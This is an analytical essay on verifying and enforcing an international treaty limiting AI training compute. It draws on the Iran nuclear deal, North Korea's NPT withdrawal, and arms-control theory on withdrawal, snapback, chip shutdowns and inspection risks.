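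To limit the damage from a stolen key, each device could have its own key, and inspectors could replace the keys regularly. Each side could also receive a cryptographic fingerprint of the records every day. If a thief stole a key in June, the fingerprints from May would still reveal any change to May's records. The inspecting body would have to investigate only the period since it could last show that the key was safe.

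The fingerprints can become unreliable. SHA-1, a method of producing them, dates from 1995, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. An operator who could do this with logs could prepare a true log and a false one that looks innocent, submit their shared fingerprint, and later show inspectors the false log.

Logs from before such a discovery would be safer, because the operator would have to match an existing fingerprint, which is much harder. Even so, while inspectors still trust the old method, they should make new fingerprints of the stored logs with a newer one and give copies to both sides. They will probably need to do this at least once during a 20-year agreement.

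Digital signatures need replacing too, since a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break the most widely used kinds. Standards for replacements have existed since 2024, but an old camera may lack the memory or computing power to use them. The equipment contract should therefore cover replacement hardware as well as software updates.

Even an authentic record is useless if nobody can read it. START I required the United States and the Soviet Union to share nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any playback equipment and formatting information the other side needed. Data centers would need a similar rule for their logs, and inspectors would need to test it regularly by opening a randomly chosen old file.

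Re-running old work is more demanding because different chips and software may round numbers differently. To check a six-year-old training run, inspectors may need the original model of chip. The inspecting body should keep a few working servers of each generation, with their original software. This would be cheap compared with operating a data center, but somebody has to set the machines aside before owners shred the last ones.

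### Keeping people who understand the systems

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Arms control organizations recruit from fields with fewer private-sector alternatives, but an AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects.

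The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already drives a brain drain. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would replace its entire staff almost three times over a 20-year agreement. The people who knew how a particular site had operated a decade earlier would be gone by the time questions about old records became hardest to answer.

Higher pay for inspectors is affordable. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many engineers $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for a month would waste about as much. Governments may still resist paying an international inspector several times as much as a minister, so the inspectorate could borrow specialists from companies and universities for fixed periods. It would have to keep them away from sites run by their former employers or by any company about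 to hire them.

A ban on frontier training might make it easier for an AI inspectorate to recruit, because many researchers would lose their jobs. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Recruitment would be harder under an agreement with a higher compute limit, since companies would still be competing for the same engineers.

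### Changing the numbers

An automatic formula would be the quickest way to update a threshold. The parties could agree, for example, to divide the limit by three every year, from 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²³ and then 1.1 × 10²³. They would not need a vote each time, but they would have to guess the rate in advance. If the compute needed for a given capability actually fell sixfold a year, the limit would be eight times too high after three years. If it fell only 1.5-fold a year, the limit would be an eighth of what it should be and would forbid harmless work.

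A formula could instead scale the limit each year to match the technical body's estimate of how much compute developers needed to reach a fixed score on agreed tests. The draft already lets that body test models from declared runs and use the results to revise thresholds. But its estimates would leave out any algorithm that a state kept secret, so they might understate progress.

A lower training limit also requires a smaller declaration size, because sixteen H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in ten weeks. If negotiators started at that size and cut it threefold a year to keep pace with algorithms, it would fall below one H100 by the third year. Starting at 1,000 H100-equivalents, the approximate level in Aguirre's proposal, would delay this until the seventh year. Formulas can therefore delay the problem, but no formula can keep a compute agreement workable for decades if algorithms keep improving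 at that rate.

Emergency powers suit sudden jumps better. The draft's 30-day emergency rule also covers the training thresholds, so if either the United States or China vetoed the change, the old limit would return even though the new method still existed. It would be safer to keep a stricter limit in force for a year unless both countries voted to remove it. To make this acceptable, the agreement could prevent the technical body from lowering the limit more than tenfold without both countries' consent.

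The European Union's AI Act offers a partial model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the European Commission can update the Act's FLOP thresholds without full approval from the European Parliament. But EU members have already accepted the Commission's authority, while the draft's technical body would have to act between rivals.

Scheduled reviews are too slow to work alone. The draft schedules them every three years, during which a threefold yearly improvement would make the limit 27 times less strict. Even a limit that lasted only two years would become nine times less strict. The parties should therefore adjust the limit automatically each year and use the reviews to correct the formula.

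Flexible rules could let one side reopen the bargain. Suppose one state has more chips and the other has better algorithms. A lower compute limit would hurt the first state more, because it relies on extra compute to make up for its weaker algorithms. The second state could call for a lower limit on safety grounds and gain an advantage. Either state could also refuse a necessary update until it received a concession on something else.

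This is a good argument against giving officials unlimited discretion, but a fixed number also changes the original bargain. Its effect shifts each year in favour of whoever improves algorithms fastest, without anyone voting on the change. Negotiators can limit later bargaining by agreeing in advance on the tests, the formula and the largest change allowed. They would still argue about the measurements, but that seems preferable to renegotiating the treaty every time someone invents a better training method.

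### Restricting research

Because compute thresholds cannot be lowered forever, Scher and colleagues also want to slow the research that makes them less effective. Their draft restricts work on better general-purpose training methods, on distributed training that could evade monitoring, and on the design and manufacture of more capable AI chips. It allows research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so using an unlisted method could be evidence of forbidden research.

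Even imperfect restrictions could help. If they reduced the yearly fall in the compute needed from threefold to 1.5-fold, the draft's hundredfold gap would last 11.4 years instead of 4.2. For the gap to last 20 years, they would have to remove about four-fifths of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, which would be hard to achieve by banning ideas.

Many scientists would object that governments should not forbid people to study and publish mathematics. Definitions of forbidden research tend to broaden, and a government could use them to punish critics or protect favoured companies. American nuclear law treats some information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in private, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. A 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb might have led to a ruling, but the government dropped it.

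Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that unrestricted progress would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous, and that monitoring those would intrude on far more people. This argument is persuasive for an agreement lasting decades, if one accepts their view of the danger. It is much weaker for an agreement of a few years, which could begin with a higher threshold and lower it as needed. Any restriction should be narrow, expire unless the parties renew it, and allow researchers to appeal to someone outside the inspectorate.

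Another practical objection is that nobody can reliably detect research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. They propose interviews, checks on where these people work, and auditors inside the organizations of greatest concern. A large secret programme would have difficulty recruiting such people unnoticed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape detection much more easily.

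Barnett adds that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not admit inspectors to classified programmes. If AI systems learn to do the research, watching human researchers will become much less useful. Inspectors would then have to check what existing models are doing on chips already in service, which is harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

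## Making withdrawal slow, visible and costly

Inspectors can check a state's chips, logs and laboratories only while its government admits them. Each year that government can compare staying in the agreement with leaving it, along with all the chips it then holds. It gains by leaving if

P × L − C > S,

where L is the value of the AI lead it could win, P is its chance of finishing the forbidden training before others stop it, C is the cost of the penalties, and S is the value of staying. Suppose S is 30 and C is 10 on some common scale. If a lead is worth 100, leaving pays only when the chance of success is above 40%. If the government expects the lead to last and values it at 1,000, a chance of just over 4% is enough. Penalties would have to rise from 10 to 370 to bring the figure back to 40%.

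Nobody can measure these values precisely. But penalties 37 times as heavy are hard to imagine between major economies, so exit terms have to work mainly by lowering P. The terms also have to keep working as the values change. A state that adds chips every year can train faster once it leaves, and a new government may want a lead more than the government that signed did.

### Why sincere promises fail

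In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over and some settlement would leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is that states have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about both. In July 1914 German leaders discounted Russian warnings because Russia would have issued the same warnings if it had been bluffing. Inspections help with this problem because it is hard to bluff about a verified chip count.

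They do much less about Fearon's other main explanation, the commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a settlement to war, but nobody can force either state to keep it once doing so is no longer in its interest. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that the same mechanism, a large, rapid shift in power that both sides can see coming, is behind several kinds of war.

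In a simplified example, two states dispute something that yields 100 a year for ten years. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the value, so each can expect 40 a year from fighting. Both would prefer an equal split, which gives each 50 a year. From the second year, however, one state will have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 72 a year from war and would accept nothing less, leaving the other at most 28. Even if the rising state gave up the full 100 in the first year, the declining state would collect only 100 + 9 × 28 = 352 over the decade. It can expect 400 by fighting immediately, so it fights. A lasting equal split would have given it 500, but the rising state cannot credibly promise one.

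If the rising state's chance of winning reached only 60%, the other state could keep 52 a year and would have no reason to fight. So the size and speed of the shift matter more than its direction.

A state that expects a lasting AI lead is in the rising state's position. It may sincerely promise not to exploit the lead, but its rival can't be sure it will keep that promise once it is ahead. The rival may therefore leave the agreement first, or attack while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state close to developing superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. That conclusion depends on governments believing that the lead would be decisive and hard to reverse, and nobody knows whether it would be.

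More information can even make matters worse. Powell points out that Britain became surer of Hitler's aims after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, which made it readier to fight. Accurate inspection reports could similarly convince a government that its rival is pulling ahead and that it should withdraw soon. Exit terms should therefore ensure that no state can gain much power in the first months after it decides to withdraw.

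### What a state could train during its notice period

Under the draft treaty's assumptions, a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. It reaches the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. The larger run is 500 times the limit and about 125 times Scher and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model they describe as near the frontier.

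The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member leave on 90 days' notice. Under a compute agreement with the same clause, a state could announce its withdrawal, start a training run over the agreed limit that day and finish it a month before the withdrawal took effect. The run would still be illegal during the notice period, but a government that has already decided to leave has little reason to be deterred by that. It could also have prepared the data and code beforehand without breaking any limit on training.

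The table shows how much training a site could do during notice periods of different lengths. It also shows, for each of two possible limits, how many chips a whole country could leave running without being able to exceed that limit.

| Notice period | FLOP from 100,000 H100s | Most H100s left on, limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Most H100s left on, limit of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 386 | 386,000 |
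| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 129 | 129,000 |
| 12 months | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 32 | 32,000 |

If the chips keep running during the notice period, a longer period gives the other parties more time to respond but also gives the leaving state more time to train, so neither ninety days' notice nor a year's protects anyone.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (*JCPOA*), is the best-documented modern case of a monitored limit that collapsed while its obligations still had years to run. Iran accepted limits and inspections, and the United States, other major powers and the European Union lifted sanctions.

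Iran had to cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98%, from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, according to a summary from Senator Manchin's office. For ten years it could enrich uranium with only about 5,000 centrifuges, all of the oldest type. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

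The deal took effect in January 2016, and the periods ran from then unless a clause specified otherwise (*Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS). The last column gives the date when Iran stopped complying.

| Length | Main obligation | Planned end | Iran stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | About 5,000 old centrifuges enriching | January 2026 | By January 2020 |
| 15 years | At most 300 kg of uranium, enriched to 3.67%, and none enriched at Fordow | January 2031 | July to November 2019 |
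| 20 years | Continuous surveillance of places that make and store centrifuge parts | January 2036 | February 2021 |
| 25 years | Access to uranium mines, surveillance of mills | January 2041 | February 2021 |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also lists permanent duties, among them membership of the NPT.

Critics of the Iran nuclear deal in 2015 mostly attacked its expiry dates. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that Iran could start building and stockpiling advanced centrifuges in year eight, giving it a "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* notes that after year 15, Iran could lawfully have produced any amount of enriched uranium, even weapons-grade. These worries about lawful preparation were reasonable, but they were never tested because the deal failed long before the dates arrived.

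**Fordow**, an enrichment plant that Iran had built underground to withstand most airstrikes, had its own rules. Iran agreed to turn it into a physics and technology centre. It could keep 1,044 centrifuges there, 348 for work without uranium and 696 idle, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's reading. This spared Iran the humiliation of closing the site, but it left working machines in a hall that an enemy would find hard to destroy. In November 2019 Iran resumed enrichment there within days of announcing that it would.

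The uranium that Iran had shipped to Russia under the deal was much harder to get back, so Iran had to enrich a new stock, which took years. This suggests that removing chips from a country is better than leaving them idle there.

#### The party that left first

Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. His administration argued that it restricted Iran's nuclear programme too little and ignored its missiles and its role in regional conflicts, according to Wasil and colleagues. The deal was a political commitment without a withdrawal clause, so he did not have to give notice. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept complying at first. It then reduced its compliance step by step as American sanctions tightened.

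So Iran, the inspected state, did not start the collapse of the nuclear deal. It had given up uranium and equipment in return for economic relief that the US president could cancel by decree. A compute agreement would have the same weakness if one side surrendered chips and the other promised only trade or access to AI services. It would be safer for both countries to accept limits on their chips.

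#### The loss of the record

In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from cameras at its centrifuge workshops, though it promised to keep them and hand them over if sanctions ended. In June 2022 it removed many of the cameras. The IAEA later concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had made, so monitoring that was supposed to last 20 years produced about five years of usable data.

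Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants until June 2025. On 12 June, Iran declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to see it the next day. Israel attacked before the visit, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. The IAEA still does not know the site's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material (Libnanews' *Iran* (2026)).

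#### The return of sanctions

*UNSC Res 2231*, the July 2015 UN Security Council resolution endorsing the Iran nuclear deal, contained an unusual enforcement mechanism called snapback. Any participant in the deal could report serious non-performance, and UN sanctions would return unless the council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Because the sanctions returned by default, Russia or China could not use a veto to protect Iran.

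Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September. They acted then largely because their right to use snapback was to lapse that October, although the limits on enrichment were to last until 2031. Russia and China refused to recognize the restored sanctions. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that a state that had left the deal could not use it.

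The sanctions did not bring the inspectors back. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China were expected to block any action (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). After American and Israeli attacks resumed in February 2026, Iran still let inspectors visit the undamaged Bushehr power plant. But a deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that they would not see the bombed sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)).

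Iran has some grounds for its objection. Its ambassador told the IAEA that the strikes made safe access "materially impossible", and the same deputy minister complained that the attackers were using the disruption they had caused as a pretext (The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*). Yet the IAEA has lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which could make up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It told its members in November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). This gap in the evidence does not prove that Iran is building a bomb.

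An attack on a data center could leave a similar gap. Suppose missiles hit a site with 100,000 H100s and the owner says every chip burned. If a tenth of them survived, or the owner had moved that many out the night before, those 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Inspectors would have to sift the rubble to check the owner's claim, and they would need the government's permission to do it.

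### North Korea's one-day notice

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection to investigate undeclared plutonium. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

In December 2002, after a new dispute with the United States, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required notice in 1993. The treaty's other members never agreed on whether this was valid. By the time of the declaration, North Korea had regained control of some 8,000 spent fuel rods that had been under seal, and it later extracted plutonium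 from them.

North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, almost four years after it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other states failed to stop the programme in that time, and the sanctions the Security Council imposed after the test did not stop it either. A state leaving a compute agreement might need only weeks to do what the agreement had prohibited.

The gap in the notice clause is easy to close by making a suspended notice lapse, so that a state that later decides to withdraw after all has to restart the full notice period. The agreement should also treat certain acts as notice of withdrawal, such as expelling inspectors or breaking the seals on a large site. Otherwise a state could avoid every duty attached to withdrawal by not announcing it.

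### Powering chips down on notice

The final article of Scher and colleagues' draft sets no end date for the agreement and lets a state leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year, the state must help the others confirm that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI. It must either transfer its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to control that the Executive Council approves or make them permanently inoperable.

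Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they readily found in past treaties. If a state carried them out, its withdrawal would be almost harmless. But the article sets no deadline within the 12 months for shutting down the chips, so a state could keep its data centers running for most of that period while it negotiated over shipping arrangements.

The agreement should therefore require large sites to power down within a day of the notice and have inspectors confirm that they stay off. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and a 90-day notice period, a country could leave up to 129,000 H100s running for hospitals, banks and other essential services, because even all of them together could not finish a forbidden training run in that time. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it could keep only 129 running, which would close nearly all its AI services.

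At 2025 prices, a country with five million idle H100s would waste about $85 million a day in hardware costs alone. This expense discourages a government from giving notice as a bargaining tactic, but it also makes an honest exit less attractive than a dishonest one. Rules that treat a state as having given notice only partly solve this problem.

Powering down a site does more to make a breakout visible than to slow it. A government can break the seals and restart the site within hours or days, though alarms would alert everyone. A delay of weeks would require removing the switches and cables that connect the servers and placing them in foreign custody. Shipping the chips abroad would cause a longer delay, just as shipping out uranium lengthened Iran's breakout time.

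### Limiting what a state can leave with

The draft's optional cap on yearly chip production is meant to stop a state from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing. The cap allows production to replace old chips and to grow modestly for approved uses.

Such a cap cannot produce a long breakout time by itself. A country with five million H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two days if it could use them all for one run. For that to take a year, the country could keep only 32,000, fewer than a single large data center holds today. A cap could more realistically stop the breakout time from shrinking, which halves each time the stock doubles. A cap on each country's stock would do this better than a cap on world production, because Powell's argument concerns changes in relative power.

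Scher and colleagues consider the more drastic option of decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke out of the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, and others would almost certainly notice. They reject this option because it would also end the safe uses of AI, and because they think inspectors can track chips well enough. The second reason is harder to accept for the period after a state withdraws, when inspectors would no longer be there to track the chips.

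The draft's stricter rules for chipmaking equipment would also help prevent a state from joining the agreement, building up a chip industry with other members' equipment and then withdrawing. Scher and colleagues call this possibility especially concerning.

### Keeping some monitoring after withdrawal

An ordinary IAEA safeguards agreement under the NPT lasts only as long as the state remains in the treaty. To limit the harm from a withdrawal, the Security Council in 2009 encouraged exporters to reserve a right to take back nuclear equipment if the buyer withdrew.

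Chip contracts could contain the same condition. A buyer would accept monitoring for the life of each chip, whether or not its government stayed in the agreement. If monitoring stopped, the seller could demand the chip back and cut off repairs, software and new chips. This would work best against countries that import nearly all their chips. It would do little to constrain the United States, where most AI chips are designed, and would become less effective against China as Chinese chip factories improved.

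A right to information about the past is probably easier to preserve. An agreement could require a state to deposit encrypted copies of its logs with a body outside its territory before withdrawing. The copies should leave the country as inspectors make them, because a promise to hand them over later gives the state something to bargain with, as Iran's camera recordings show.

### Responding in proportion

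Most violations will be late reports, miscounted chips and arguments about access. If the only response is to end the agreement, governments will ignore small violations until they become large.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then require more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but shortened the deadline for an answer, which is ten days under the Convention.

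Even so, a site of 100,000 H100s could perform 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in five days, or 43 times the draft's limit. The response should therefore begin with a temporary step that doesn't require a finding of guilt. If inspectors lose access to a large site, its chips could be switched off until the inspectors regain access, however long the parties argue.

The Council is also poorly placed to judge its own members, since neither the United States nor China is likely to vote for sanctions on itself. The same problem arose in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The plan included punishments that no great power could veto, and the Soviet Union would not accept them.

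### Penalties that return by themselves

Snapback is the part of the Iran deal most worth copying. Once a party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to block their return. A compute agreement could similarly suspend penalties and restore them automatically unless both main parties agreed to keep them suspended.

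Iran's case suggests several changes to the mechanism. It should last at least as long as the longest obligation it protects, so that no party has to use it early for fear of losing it. The agreement should specify whether a party that has withdrawn may still trigger the mechanism. The mechanism also has to work faster, because a site with 100,000 chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP during a 30-day wait.

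Trade sanctions are a doubtful penalty between the United States and China because they would hurt both economies, and either government could come under pressure at home to delay them. A more credible penalty would be to lift one state's limits on the day inspectors report that the other has restarted its chips. The cheater would then face the race it had hoped to avoid. But that race would also bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, so the penalty is useful only as a deterrent.

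### Sharing control of the chips

When states control dangerous equipment and outsiders only inspect it, the outsiders have no direct way to stop a state from using it after withdrawing. As Mayhew and colleagues recount, American advisers warned in 1946 that inspection "superimposed on an otherwise uncontrolled exploitation of atomic energy" would not be an adequate safeguard. Shared control of AI chips would let other parties shut down a state's chips after it had decided to leave the agreement.

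Scher and colleagues list three versions, though their draft does not require any of them. The United States and China could each install killswitches in the other's clusters that could permanently shut down the chips there. New chips could contain locks that stop them from working unless several parties keep renewing a licence. Or states could place important AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate it.

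**Killswitches** would give the fastest response, but they would create a new reason to strike first. In a crisis over Taiwan, for instance, each government could fear that the other was about to disable its military and hospital computers, and might act first. Powell's analysis includes such first-strike advantages among the causes of war. A hacker who found the shutdown signal could do the same damage in peacetime.

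Licences are less abrupt because they expire on a known date. How long they should last depends on how much training a state could do before they expire. A licence for a site of 100,000 H100s would have to last less than three hours to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but could last 115 days under a limit of 10²⁷. For a country with five million chips, a licence under the higher limit could last only about two days. Refusing to renew a licence would still cause enormous disruption, so the parties would need a rule against refusing renewal while inspectors had full access.

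Both methods depend on hardware that a hostile government could not alter while holding the chips, and no such hardware exists today. Placing the chips abroad avoids this problem because a host country can cut the power without having to trust any electronics, although the owner may then try to coerce the host. The United States and China are unlikely to send their military computers abroad, but they might agree to it for some of the largest commercial clusters.

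### Protective actions and the danger of war

As a last resort, the draft authorizes "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Any party may take them when it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. They may also be taken against countries that never joined or have withdrawn.

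Under the draft, a party should try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before it acts, except in emergencies. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians, and must not be used to seize territory or change a government. The party must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate for it, and the Executive Council reviews each case afterwards.

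Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force anyway if they believed their survival was at stake, and that explicit rules deter violations and reduce misuse. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These are real precedents, but all involved a much stronger attacker and a target without nuclear weapons. A promise by China not to retaliate for an American strike on a Chinese data center, or the reverse, would be worth very little.

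The legal basis is also weak. The UN Charter recognizes self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many states reject pre-emptive strikes even against an army preparing to attack. A training run is a much less obvious case for self-defence. The parties could waive their own right to complain, but not that of countries that had never signed.

Inspection findings could become triggers for war, and this danger deserves the most attention. Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. When the board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, Trump said he was ready to strike another fortified site near Natanz if a threat arose there, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *США провели через МАГАТЕ резолюцію щодо ядерної програми Ірану* (2026). The finding may not have caused Israel's attack, since such operations take months to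 plan. But the pattern gives governments reason to withhold information from inspectors, and gives board members reason to hesitate before voting.

Using force may also destroy the evidence needed to decide when to stop. Under the draft, an action stops when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased. In Iran, inspectors had not entered the bombed sites 17 months after the first strikes. The director-general said in November 2026 that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the uranium stocks at the affected sites for about that long (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026)). The draft also allows the attacker to decide for itself that the threat has ended, but an attacker that cannot count the surviving chips may be unwilling to do so.

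Powell argues that a state may also attack because it expects removing a threat once to be less of a burden than deterring it year after year. If a country left the agreement and kept its chips, its rivals would have to watch it and stay ready to strike for decades, and some might decide to attack early instead.

The draft could lower these risks by forbidding any attack on a state that leaves openly and keeps its large sites verifiably off and open to inspectors. At present it says only that cooperation during the 12 months will help to avoid protective actions. Under the new rule, force would still be possible against a state that restarted its chips or expelled the inspectors, so a government that only wanted to leave would have a strong reason to do neither.

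A small or medium-sized country would probably value that guarantee. The United States and China might not need it, because their nuclear weapons already discourage attack. For them, the exit terms most likely to matter are those that take effect before anyone has to threaten force: the chips are already off, the equipment has already left the country, and the rival is free to respond the same day.

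## Judging whether states would sign and stay in

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections would help because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each visit would also give inspectors a chance to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government had made a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. The two governments disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

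Better instruments would reduce uncertainty about training compute, but governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept and how much information to reveal to a rival to reduce it.

### The risk of proving compliance

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons on both sides. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to do so because the inspections needed to prove compliance can also make a state easier to attack. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can normally prove its compliance by letting the other side look.

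Their condition for a deal that relies only on satellites, spies and other unilateral intelligence is, leaving out a small discount for time,

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k,

where λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that the rival detects a round, S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what a successful cheater gains compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying.

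Suppose λ is 10%, S is 20 and k is 1. If success is worth 60, the rival's chance of detection in each round, τ, must be at least 17%. If success is worth 150, τ must be at least 67%, and at 220 no detection rate is high enough. Inspections raise τ, but they may also make the inspected state easier to attack. If any access that raises τ above 50% would tempt the rival to strike, a deal is possible when success is worth 60 but not when it is worth 150.

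A government that expects a decisive lead from AI would put G very high. A compute agreement between such governments therefore needs a high chance of detecting violations, which requires the kind of access that exposes the most information.

Coe and Vaynman support their account with three cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower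 could monitor without the other's help.

These cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Earlier scholars blamed domestic politics more than the risk of exposure. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block agreements only because any monitoring strict enough to satisfy them would reveal too much. The 1963 talks fit either explanation, because a government could have wanted seven visits if three left too much doubt or if its legislature would have rejected three.

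### A technology with civilian and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why exposure is a bigger problem for some technologies than for others. They consider how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. They find four patterns in case studies of 24 military technologies.

| | Used for a few tasks | Used widely |
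|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few barriers, as with long-range missiles | Limited access can suffice, as with warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Intrusive inspections are needed but tolerable, as with nuclear technology | Almost no agreements, as with drones and cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Their method is limited because each group contains only a handful of the 24 technologies, and sorting them required judgment. They hold other influences constant and do not claim that technology decides the outcome.

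Data centers seem to belong in the dead zone, because an owner can switch one from permitted to forbidden work in hours. The same site may serve banks, scientists and an intelligence agency, so an inspector looking for one training run could learn about all of these users.

States could move large training runs out of the dead zone by confining them to dedicated sites. Inspectors there would see model developers' secrets but not those of armed forces or banks. The arrangement would resemble civilian nuclear power, where inspections are intrusive but limited to a narrow industry. States would still need to check that no other sites were being used for training, and companies could no longer move chips freely between training and other jobs. But fewer places would need the deepest access.

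### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that in AI these familiar problems make one another worse. If inspectors record a data center's power use in fine detail, software that can detect a forbidden run in the recording may also reveal how often the developer starts experiments and how reliably its chips work. A rival that combines the recording with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers may work out when the next model is due.

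The developer's government then restricts the data. Inspectors become less certain, and opponents of the agreement cite the uncertainty as proof that nobody can verify it. To satisfy them, negotiators ask for more access, which makes the inspected government more afraid of spying. Better software can speed up the cycle because it extracts more secrets from the same recording, and it also helps cheaters find new ways to hide.

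Daley takes the domestic part of the argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a test ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out and what would happen to a state that was caught. Neither side's standard for verification followed directly from the science. Opponents of a compute agreement could similarly treat every imaginable hidden cluster as a reason to reject it.

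The argument is plausible, but Daley does not measure how strong these effects are. The cycle can also run the other way, because a few years of inspections that find no violations may calm domestic opponents and make a government less nervous about visitors. New START's inspections ran for years without setting off the cycle Daley describes, though they covered missiles and bombers, which reveal less about a country's economy than its data centers do.

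His warning about stored data is particularly important for a long commitment, because a government has to consider what better software could extract from its records in 15 years as well as what a rival could learn from them today. This concern conflicts with the need for logs that survive a long break in inspections. Cryptographic fingerprints largely avoid the conflict because they reveal almost nothing about the logs, so inspectors could keep them for decades. Encrypted copies of full logs held abroad are riskier, since a rival could save them until it could break the encryption.

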